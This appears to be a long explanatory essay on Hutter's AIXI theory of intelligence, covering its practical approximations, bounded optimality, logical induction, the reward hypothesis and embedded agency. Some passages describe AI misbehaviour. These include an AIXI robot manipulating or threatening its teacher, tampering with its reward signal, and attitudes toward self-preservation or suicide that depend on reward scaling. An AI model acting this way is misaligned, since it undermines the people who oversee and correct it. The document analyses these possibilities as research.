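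*Context tree weighting*, a data compression method, replaces the universal mixture. It turns the history into a string of bits and considers only hypotheses in which the probability of the next bit depends on at most the last $D$ bits. Each hypothesis is a tree of questions about those bits. The first question might be whether the last bit was 1, with a second question about the bit before it only if the answer is no. Each branch specifies a context, and the method counts the zeros and ones that have followed that context so far. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the probability that the next bit is 1 is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$, so three ones and one zero give 0.7. Smaller trees start with more weight, following Occam's razor.

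The number of trees grows roughly as $2^{2^D}$, far too many to list, but they share their branches. For each context $s$ shorter than $D$ bits, the method stores

$$P_s=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{count}}(s)+\tfrac12\,P_{0s}\,P_{1s}.$$

Here $P_{\text{count}}(s)$ is the probability of all the bits that have followed $s$, computed from their counts alone. The other term covers the trees that also use the bit before $s$. A new bit affects only the contexts that match the recent past, so updating the exact average over all the trees takes a number of steps proportional to $D$.

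*Monte Carlo tree search* replaces expectimax. In a grid game used by Veness and colleagues, considering every possible future twelve cycles ahead would mean considering about 69 billion, so their agent samples 500. In each sample, it favours actions that have done well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and draws the environment's responses from the mixture. Once it goes beyond the part of the tree it has already built, it chooses actions at random up to the horizon. As the number of samples grows, its estimates of the actions' values converge to the expectimax values.

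The researchers let the agent learn each game and then tested it for 5,000 cycles. In a separate test, they replaced the tree search with a cruder planner, which evaluates each possible next action as if all later actions were random.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Reward per cycle, tree search | Reward per cycle, cruder planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
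| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 25,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 500,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker, a three-card game | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The agent came close to the best possible play in all eight and did at least as well as two rival learning programs. It also played a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only its immediate surroundings, and learned to find food and flee from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

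An agent can do well at Tiger without instrumental curiosity, although the game looks like a test of it. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold lies behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 points, opening the wrong one loses 100, and listening loses 1 but indicates the tiger's position with 85 per cent reliability. With no information, opening a door is worth −45 on average. After one report it is worth −6.5, and after two that agree it is worth about 6.7. An agent that compares only these immediate rewards will listen until the reports favour one door by two, which earns about 1.08 per cycle. It listens because the expected loss is smaller than from opening a door, without foreseeing any use for the information, which explains how the cruder planner could do so well.

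Extended Tiger is a better test. The agent starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before it can open a door, so it has to listen to inform a choice two steps later. The tree search managed this, but the cruder planner scored about what an agent would get by staying in the chair and listening forever.

MC-AIXI-CTW's curiosity about the rules of the games came from random actions that Veness and colleagues added, not from the agent's own reasoning. They added them because the agent looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, too short a horizon for most exploration to bring a benefit. The probability of acting at random fell slowly over time, and in tic-tac-toe the agent was still choosing 61 per cent of its actions at random after half a million cycles.

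### The principle or the two algorithms

Context tree weighting dates from 1995 and the tree search from 2006, and neither depends on Hutter's theory, which supplied the purpose for combining them. Veness and colleagues conclude, as the cruder planner's results suggest, that an accurate model mattered more than deep planning on most of these games. The model could be accurate because the games suited the hypotheses. The agent's memory of 96 bits covers almost nine cycles in Tiger, but fewer than four in Pac-Man, where each cycle takes 26 bits.

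The experiments therefore support the general approach of averaging over many models, favouring simple ones and looking ahead. They don't test the universal prior, since almost all computable environments are missing from the agent's mixture. They also don't show that curiosity about a new environment follows from maximising reward when computation is limited, because the exploration was added by hand.

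Later work has mostly enlarged the set of hypotheses. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) lets the trees use logical tests on the whole history, not only on recent bits. It describes building a good practical approximation as a problem that is still open after twenty years.

The set of models, however large, stays fixed once the agent starts, and more data cannot make up for a missing model. In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) let a person add models while the agent runs. Each new model starts with the weight it would have if it had so far predicted exactly as well as the mixture, and its weight then rises or falls according to how well it predicts reward. They tested this agent on tasks that included controlling an epidemic in a large contact network, and it quickly made use of better models when they were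 added. Each model also comes with a policy for later actions, so the agent maximises only over its present action.

Other work includes networks trained to imitate universal prediction and Kim and Lee's small planning-free agent. Genewein and colleagues concluded in 2026 that a practical algorithm that scales "remains elusive" and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compared the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't specify how to build a modern engine.

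### Intelligence as coping with scarcity

The computer scientist Pei Wang rejects the assumption behind the comparison with thermodynamics, that AIXI is an ideal form of intelligence. Since the 1990s he has defined intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has fixed hardware, must answer by a deadline, and may face a question it has never prepared for. On this view, a machine with unlimited time doesn't represent perfect intelligence, because it never has to adapt with insufficient resources.

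Wang's reasoning system NARS divides its limited time among many questions according to their urgency and expected usefulness. It gives the best answer it has found so far and may revise it later. It also assigns each belief a confidence based on how much evidence supports it. With the usual setting, nine observations give a confidence of 0.9, and confidence never reaches 1. The system also has to forget. AIXI needs no attention, rules of thumb or forgetting, so none of these can be derived from its definition.

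This part of the objection is right. Wang's definition is less convincing, since nobody becomes less intelligent when given an extra hour to think. Wang can reply that resources would still be scarce, because there are always harder questions. But then AIXI could still correctly describe what scarce resources should be used for, even if it leaves out how to use them.

Chollet objects that skill alone doesn't measure intelligence. His objection also concerns efficiency, but mainly efficiency in using knowledge and experience, where AIXI does well. His 2019 paper mentions computing time and energy as other things one could measure, but leaves them out of its formula. Hutter considers separating data from computing time a simplification, and one of the key insights that made an elegant theory possible. Wang thinks it removes the very thing a theory of intelligence should study.

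Another version of the objection concerns learning. AIXI's set of hypotheses includes the true environment if that environment is computable, so AIXI can in principle finish learning. A real agent may never be able to store a full description of its world. For example, a courier who keeps moving between towns but can remember only one town's streets has to keep relearning them for as long as the job lasts.

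Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the big world hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their agent is a finite pattern inside a world that can run any program, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The world is always larger than the agent it contains, so the agent's capacity is limited without a constraint imposed from outside. They also prove that an agent that stops learning falls short of the best it could do.

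That second result depends on the agent's goal, *interactivity*, which is high when the agent's behaviour keeps becoming more complex but stays predictable from its own past. The practical measure is how much worse the agent would predict if it stopped learning. An agent with this goal has to keep learning almost by definition, and the goal resembles Schmidhuber's compression progress. An agent that wants only reward might find a safe situation with steady reward and lose nothing if it stopped learning. The argument from a big world shows that a limited agent may need to learn forever, but whether it does depends on its rewards.

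### Learning by thinking

The omission is clearest in mathematics. To calculate the weights in its mixture exactly, AIXI has to know what every program will print. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and one program searches for a counterexample and prints a symbol if it finds one. AIXI knows from the start whether that symbol will ever appear, so it has no reason to investigate the conjecture.

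Hutter gives the example of RSA encryption, which relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy, while recovering them from their product takes an enormous amount of calculation. The product still determines the primes completely, and a very short program can find them if it has enough time. Hutter therefore calls decryption "easy" for AIXI, which needs only the few bits of experience that tell it decryption is wanted.

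Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 by correctly saying whether a large number has an even number of prime factors. It can guess now, or do the calculation first and lose 0.2 in other rewards. Before calculating, it gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so guessing is worth 0.5 and calculating first is worth 0.8. The calculation therefore has a value of 0.3, just as a tip about a horse race can have value. AIXI has unlimited computation, so answering immediately is already worth 1 and the calculation could only reduce its reward.

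Curiosity about a theorem therefore cannot follow from AIXI's definition, even as a means to reward. It would arise only in an agent that doesn't yet know all the consequences of its beliefs, as is true of every real agent. Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed of quantum computers, among the recent achievements of AI systems. A system that finds such a proof has learned something important without new data about the world, but in Hutter's theory this doesn't count as learning.

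### AIXI as a standard to approach

Defenders of AIXI can reply that an ideal need not include a method for achieving it. Veness and colleagues compare AIXI to the minimax principle in game theory, which defines perfect play in chess but doesn't provide a way to compute it in the time available. Programmers made useful chess programs by having them search as far ahead as they could and estimate the value of the positions where the search stopped.

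This reply works fairly well for learning from data and for planning. A small mixture still updates by Bayes's rule, and an agent that searches only a few steps ahead still prefers a larger, later reward if it lies within the horizon. The reply works less well for curiosity, since MC-AIXI-CTW uses random actions to explore.

The reply fails for thinking. The closer an agent is to AIXI, the less it gains from thinking, and AIXI itself gains nothing. AIXI specifies which answer a calculation should reach, but not which calculation to do first or when to stop and act. A limited agent has to make both of those decisions well.

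### Bounded optimality

In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different ideal in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They don't ask for the best action in each situation. They ask for the best program that a given machine can run:

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}_M} V(p,M,E).$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_M$ is the set of programs that fit on machine $M$, and $V$ is the average success of program $p$ when it runs on $M$ in the class of environments $E$. A slow program does badly because the environment keeps changing while it calculates.

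One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail. A careful program reads 99 per cent of addresses correctly but takes three seconds per letter, while a quick one reads 95 per cent correctly and takes half a second. When a letter arrives every second, the quick program sorts more letters correctly on this machine, but the careful one does so on a machine six times as fast. The best program for a machine only has to outperform the others on it. It doesn't have to work out how long to think, which would take time too.

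Under bounded optimality, the argument from reward takes its original form again. If a trait makes programs on a given machine more successful, after accounting for the time and memory it uses, the best program will tend to have it. This argument can explain attention and forgetting, as well as curiosity about a theorem when the answer is worth the calculation. It also allows for an inborn taste for novelty, which may take less computation than estimating the value of each piece of information.

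But the conclusion now depends on the particular machine and its surroundings. Where deadlines are short and the environment is familiar, the best program may be a list of reflexes that neither learns nor plans. Somebody also has to specify the class of environments and how likely each one is, which brings back the problem of the prior. Because finding the best program can be intractable, Russell and Subramanian also studied a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine. AIXI*tl* can't substitute for the best program, because it needs about $2^l$ times as much computing time as the programs it competes with.

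### Logical induction

Bounded optimality rewards useful thinking but doesn't specify what beliefs about an unproved theorem would be reasonable. *Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) addresses this with a method that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it day by day, while a separate process slowly lists proved theorems.

The standard for good revision comes from betting. It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. The prices are acceptable if no reasonably fast trading program, whatever its strategy, can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets this standard, but it is far too slow for practical use.

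A trader could get rich by selling shares in the statements that the 10th, 100th, 1,000th and later such digits of π are 7 if the price of each new statement stayed at 0.5. The prices must therefore approach 0.1, unless a fast program can find a pattern in those digits. If a fast program can generate a series of statements that are all provable, their prices approach 1, often long before anyone has found the proofs. The method thus learns from experience with mathematics, much as Solomonoff's predictor learns from a sequence.

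Logical induction is the only one of the replies with a worked-out theory of learning by thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the method's current probabilities come to roughly match the expected values it assigns to its later ones. This is a partial step towards putting a value on thought, because an agent can rely on such probabilities when deciding whether further calculation is worthwhile.

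The theory does not derive curiosity, however. Its process lists theorems in an order that doesn't depend on what would be useful or interesting to know, and the method has no actions or rewards. A curious mathematician decides which problem to work on. Getting that behaviour would require giving the beliefs to an agent that chooses its own calculations, each of which takes time. The agent's curiosity about theorems could then follow from reward, but only given a standard for beliefs that Hutter's principle doesn't contain.

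## What the theory takes as given: a reward and a boundary

Even an agent with unlimited computing power needs a goal and a world to pursue it in. In Hutter's theory, the agent's goal is given by a numerical reward it receives in every cycle, and the agent exchanges actions and observations with a world it is not part of. The derivation of learning, planning and curiosity relies on both assumptions without justifying them.

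### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number, called the reward, that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* combines this with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

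In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argue that the abilities we associate with intelligence arise because they serve reward. A squirrel that maximises food needs perception to recognise good nuts, memory to find the ones it buried, and some social skill to keep other squirrels from stealing them. Nobody has to specify these abilities one by one. Hutter likewise infers that an agent that earns the most reward will have whatever traits help to earn it. But he averages over all computable environments, while Silver and colleagues rely on a single rich one. They need no universal prior, but their conclusion depends on the squirrel's surroundings, since a caged squirrel with a full bowl would need hardly any of these abilities.

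Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single reward number discards information an intelligent agent needs. They would give the agent a separate reward for each objective. Suppose a delivery robot knows two routes. The first scores 8 for speed and 2 for economy, and the second scores 3 and 7. A robot that receives only the totals gets 10 for both. If fuel prices rise and economy counts double, the totals should become 12 and 17, but the robot can't work this out from the old totals.

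The objection is serious for an agent that keeps only such a record, but less so for AIXI, which also predicts its observations. If those observations include speed and fuel use, AIXI can recalculate the value of each route once it has learned the new weighting. But a single reward still requires a weighting, which some goals don't have.

### Goals that no reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) examines *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the agent's most recent experience. It proves that for some tasks no such reward exists, and gives efficient algorithms that construct one for a given task or determine that none exists.

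A reward doesn't always distinguish success at a task from failure. For example, an agent goes back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and its task is to press the same colour in both, either red or green. If "always red" and "always green" both earn the highest possible reward, then the two buttons in each room must be equally good choices. Pressing red in one room and green in the other therefore earns just as much, even though it fails the task.

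*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts from preferences between histories instead of from desired behaviour. Its reason is that an agent whose goal already spelled out the right behaviour would have little left to work out. The preferences also cover gambles, in which chance decides which history occurs. The paper considers five conditions:

1. **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
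2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
4. **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal indifference.** Putting an event $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends only on $t$.

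Write $u(h)$ for the worth of history $h$. The paper proves that a Markov reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ with

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

exist exactly when the preferences meet all five conditions. The task with the buttons violates the fifth. A run of red presses and a run of green ones are equally good, but putting a red press in front spoils only the green run.

The first four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history, as AIXI's can. The reward in each cycle can be the change in the history's worth, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$. In the two-room example, the agent could lose a point whenever it changes colour. Whoever calculates such rewards may need a complete memory of the past, which is difficult in practice but possible in principle.

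Some goals fail even the first four conditions. Suppose a hospital wants a scheduling agent that never accepts a higher risk of a patient's death to save money, and considers money only when choosing between equally safe plans. If a death reduces reward by a million units, the agent will still accept a one in two million risk of death for a saving worth one unit. A larger penalty only lowers the risk it accepts. An infinite penalty fails too, because all plans with any risk of death would then be equally bad. The goal violates continuity, so no reward can express it.

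This goal is coherent, and a designer might want an agent to pursue it, though people may not really have it themselves (those who say that no sum is worth a life still risk lives by driving to the shops). Premise 2 of the argument for AIXI, that any goal can be expressed as a reward, is therefore too strong. It holds for goals that meet the four conditions.

### AIXI with other utilities

Rewards also have a practical drawback. AIXI receives them from its environment, so it can increase them by gaining control over whoever provides them. Hutter listed manipulating or threatening a teacher among the things an AIXI robot might do in society. He also considered whether the robot would tamper with its own reward signal, as people take drugs, and thought this unlikely because it would die and get little reward in the long run. That reason applies only to tampering that shortens the robot's life.

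Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let AIXI pursue a wider range of goals. Like the utility agents described earlier, theirs scores its own history instead of adding up rewards. The score, its *utility function* $u$, covers every possible history, including histories that end. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi,u}=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\left[u(h)\right],$$

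where $h$ is now the history of its whole life. The usual discounted reward is one such function, and the score of a knowledge-seeking agent is another.

Under some utility functions, no policy is best. One example is the earlier prize that an agent can take only once and that is worth slightly more in every cycle. Without discounting, waiting one more cycle is always better, but waiting forever brings nothing. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring that a long enough opening part of a history determine its utility to any desired precision, and they prove that a best policy then exists. A utility function that scores 1 if the agent never breaks a promise and 0 if it does fails this requirement, because an agent that has kept every promise so far may still break one later. A version in which later breaches matter less and less can meet it.

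A utility function of this kind still depends only on the agent's own history. A father who wants his daughter to be safe abroad wants more than reassuring letters. But if the letters and everything else he ever observes are the same in two possible worlds, his history is the same in both. The function must then give both worlds the same value, even if his daughter is safe in only one.

### Where goals come from

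Someone else chooses AIXI's final goal, whether it is given as a reward or a utility function. AIXI does form subordinate goals, such as getting the key when a locked door stands between it and a reward. But maximising expected reward can't determine what should count as reward, because that choice would need some further standard of success.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats goals as fixed before the agent meets any environment, whether they are the agent's own or its designer's. On this view, forming goals comes before intelligence, which is only a matter of achieving them. This suits machines built to serve people's ends, but it is less convincing for people themselves. The completeness condition assumes that the agent already has a complete ranking, but a judge torn between justice and mercy may have no ranking of the two. She has to form one, and most of us would count doing that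 well as a sign of intelligence, or at least of wisdom.

A defender of the theory could reply that the judge is only finding out what she wanted all along, and so is learning about a fixed but unknown reward, which the theory can handle. That may be right in some cases. But if her reflection creates the ranking, there is nothing yet to learn about, and Hutter's principle doesn't cover how to reflect. The derivation accounts for intelligence in choosing means, but not for the choice of final ends.

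### An agent outside its world

Genewein and colleagues describe universal AI as "theoretically well understood", which is fair for an agent that acts on its world from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not computed by the game. A real agent, however, is a physical object in the world it acts on. Its processor gives off heat, and people can open its case and change its program.

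AIXI can't simply discover that it is such an object, because all its hypotheses are programs. These programs receive AIXI's actions as input, so they don't have to compute them. But if AIXI's inner workings affect its observations in another way, such as through its processor's heat, a complete description of its world may have to include those workings, and no program can compute what AIXI does. The true world may therefore be missing from AIXI's mixture, and in that case Solomonoff's guarantee that forecasts approach the truth doesn't apply.

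AIXI therefore knows little about itself. It can calculate its next action, but none of its hypotheses describes how its actions are produced. It can consider a world in which its actions stop having any effect, something like paralysis, but not one in which a surgeon rewires it to choose by a different rule. Its formula assumes that it will make every later choice by the present rule.

The nearest thing to death in the theory is a program that stops responding. *Value Under Ignorance*, by Wyeth and Hutter, compares two interpretations of this. One is that the agent dies and gets no further reward. The other is only that this hypothesis makes no more predictions, so the agent doesn't know what comes next. For the second interpretation, the paper examines a cautious rule that assumes the worst possible continuation.

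The choice can reverse the agent's behaviour. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but half the time the environment stops responding before giving the reward. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, and the reward in cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

| What happens after the last response | Value of always playing safe | Value of always taking the risk |
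|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Unknown, so assume the lowest possible reward | 1 | 4/3 |

Under the second interpretation, the agent prefers the risk because the worst outcome it considers is a reward of 1 in every later cycle. The two interpretations agree if 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program tends to stop responding when the agent would die.

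Even the first interpretation has an odd consequence, which Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter studied in 2016. If death counts as zero reward, an agent that expects 0.5 per cycle prefers to live. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, the same life brings −0.5 per cycle and the agent prefers to die, even though the subtraction doesn't change how it ranks lives that never end. Hutter had earlier suggested that AIXI's attitude to suicide would depend on its upbringing, in particular on whether it came to expect maximal or minimal reward after death. He left open whether it could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in.

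### What a theory of embedded agents has to solve

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, divides these difficulties into four groups, beginning with decisions. An agent outside its world can ask what would happen if it acted differently, but an agent that knows its own program may be able to prove that it will take a $10 note and leave a $5 one. "I take the $5" then contradicts something the agent knows, and in logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that taking the $5 would make it rich.

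The second group concerns models of the world. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, and a complete model would have to include the agent and the model itself. Third, the agent can rewrite itself or build a successor, and it must ensure that the result pursues the same goals even if the result is too clever to predict. Last, the agent consists of parts, and a part that is good at solving problems may pursue a different goal from the agent's.

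In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, Wyeth and Hutter analyse the most direct way of putting AIXI into its world. Their "joint AIXI" uses Solomonoff's prior for the whole history, so a single program has to explain the agent's actions as well as its observations. Others had usually assumed this approach fails, but nobody had proved it.

The proof uses a simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, because the rule is a short program that never makes a wrong prediction. But for at least one sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match its action. Its hypotheses must predict actions as well as rewards, so one that contains the copying rule can lose weight to others that predict the actions better but get the rewards wrong.

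The result is narrower than the general suspicion, because the proof assumes that an adversary chooses an incomputable sequence of actions. Joint AIXI may never act that way, so it may still behave well in reasonable environments. Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial remedy. If the agent rescales the mixture's probabilities to add up to one, it learns every deterministic environment that keeps responding, whatever actions it takes. They doubt that this extends to noisy environments.

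Rescaling doesn't put AIXI's own behaviour among its hypotheses, and when one AIXI meets another, the other's behaviour is missing too. Suppose Ann and Bob play a game, and each has a list of strategies the other might be using. Ann works out her best reply to the strategies on her list, but that reply isn't on Bob's list. If he adds it, his best reply changes, and the new one may be missing from Ann's list. If she adds that, her best reply changes too. They need lists that already contain the best replies to those same lists. Game theorists call this the *grain of truth* problem.

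### The repair

Meulemans and colleagues, a group that includes Hutter, construct an agent that solves this problem for itself and for others like it.

1. They replace environments with *universes*. A universe is a probability rule for the entire history, so it covers the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards.
2. The agent forms a mixture $\rho$ of universes, with more weight on simpler ones, and updates the weights after each of its own actions as well as after each observation. An action is now evidence about which universe the agent is in.
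3. For each available action $a$, it uses the forecast $\rho(e\mid h\,a)$ of what follows if it takes $a$, and plans for the highest expected reward.
4. Meulemans and colleagues then choose the set of universes so that it includes universes containing this same agent.

Joint AIXI already takes the first three steps. The fourth requires a reflective oracle, the imaginary device mentioned earlier. Given a machine and a number $p$, the oracle answers whether the machine will output 1 with a probability above $p$. The machine can also query the oracle, which could create a paradox. Suppose a machine queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. The machine then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly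 one half, and neither answer is false.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that such an oracle exists. A machine with access to it can form the mixture over all universes of this kind and plan with it. The agent is therefore such a machine, and its hypotheses include a universe that contains it, provided that the rest of that universe needs nothing stronger than the oracle. Its forecasts of its own observations and actions then approach the true probabilities. If several of these agents interact, each eventually plays close to a best reply to its own beliefs.

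Meulemans and colleagues offer an alternative oracle that answers questions only about the mixture's forecasts. It stays closer to Solomonoff's method because it doesn't arbitrarily reassign the probability of programs that stop responding. But each machine can query it only a limited number of times per output bit, so an agent that uses it has to approximate its plans.

Because the embedded agent treats its own actions as evidence, it can behave differently from AIXI. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, they get a reward of 3 each, and if neither does, they get 1 each. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. AIXI doesn't cooperate in a single round, since refusing brings a higher reward whatever the other agent does. An embedded agent may believe that the other agent runs a program like its own, and so expect their choices to match with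 some probability $q$. Its expected reward is then $3q$ if it cooperates and $q+5(1-q)$ if it refuses, so it cooperates if $q$ is above 5/7.

The universal prior favors such beliefs. A program for a universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit policy describes the policy only once, so it is about 1,000 bits shorter than one for two unrelated policies of that length. Philosophers disagree about whether cooperating for this reason is rational, since neither agent's choice causes the other's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is, because an embedded agent's decision is part of how its universe unfolds, not an intervention from outside.

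The repair relies on the strong assumption that all the agents consult the same oracle, whose answers are consistent with one another. This solves the hardest part of mutual prediction before the agents interact. The agents are also incomputable, and Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical version will probably lack the grain of truth that their theorems require. Wyeth and Hutter are more optimistic about computation, because a computer can approximate the answers of at least one reflective oracle in the limit, and can therefore approximate an AIXI that uses that oracle in the same sense. Safe self-modification, one of Demski and Garrabrant's problems, remains open.

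### What survives of learning, planning and curiosity

The agent still learns, and it now also learns about itself. The guarantee still covers only the course of action the agent takes, so the agent may not learn what other actions would have led to. Unlike AIXI, the agent can also mistake its own choice of a door for evidence that the door is safe, until experience corrects it.

With a reflective oracle, the agent can still plan for its entire future, but it does so by ignoring its forecasts of its own later actions and assuming that it will choose each of them well. It would therefore probably keep returning to rooms where radiation makes it misbehave, as AIXI would. Other versions of the agent plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on self-prediction after that. Meulemans and colleagues prove that on some universal machines these versions never come to act optimally by their own beliefs.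 The proof also covers Self-AIXI, and they take it to refute the conjecture that Self-AIXI fails only in exotic cases, although the machine in the proof was itself designed to produce the failure.

Curiosity is affected the most when the agent is embedded. Good's theorem assumes that the act of getting information doesn't itself change the expected reward of each action, but for an embedded agent it can. In the earlier case of the reliable predictor and the two boxes, an embedded agent that trusts the predictor expects $1 if it looks out of the window and $2 if it doesn't. It therefore refuses free information, which AIXI has no reason to do, and in this case it ends up with more money.

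Bad priors are also more dangerous for an embedded agent. A dogmatic AIXI believes that its world will punish a departure from routine, while an embedded agent can take the departure itself as evidence that it lives in a poor universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such beliefs can make any deterministic policy the agent's best response. They leave to future work how an agent could explore safely enough to correct these beliefs.

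### Self-awareness and consciousness

In 2012 Hutter suggested that self-awareness, in a technical sense, might require only that an agent recursively has and uses a model of itself, including parts of its own algorithm. He left open whether AIXI qualifies. The boundary around AIXI suggests that it doesn't fully qualify, since its hypotheses don't include an agent that reasons as it does. The embedded agent comes much closer, because its mixture predicts the actions of an agent that uses the same mixture.

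Meulemans and colleagues connect this to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory of consciousness. He proposes that the feeling of being conscious comes from a model of one's own attention, which helps people predict and control themselves and understand others. The agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe uses knowledge of itself to predict others. If Graziano is right about what consciousness is for, the agent performs part of that function, but this doesn't show that it has experiences.

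Hutter was more reserved, calling consciousness possibly the most mysterious trait of the human mind. He doubted whether anyone could ever say anything rigorous about it in AIXI, and considered the question beyond his expertise. He allowed that consciousness might always lie outside any formal theory, but still thought it important to study the best available formal substitute.
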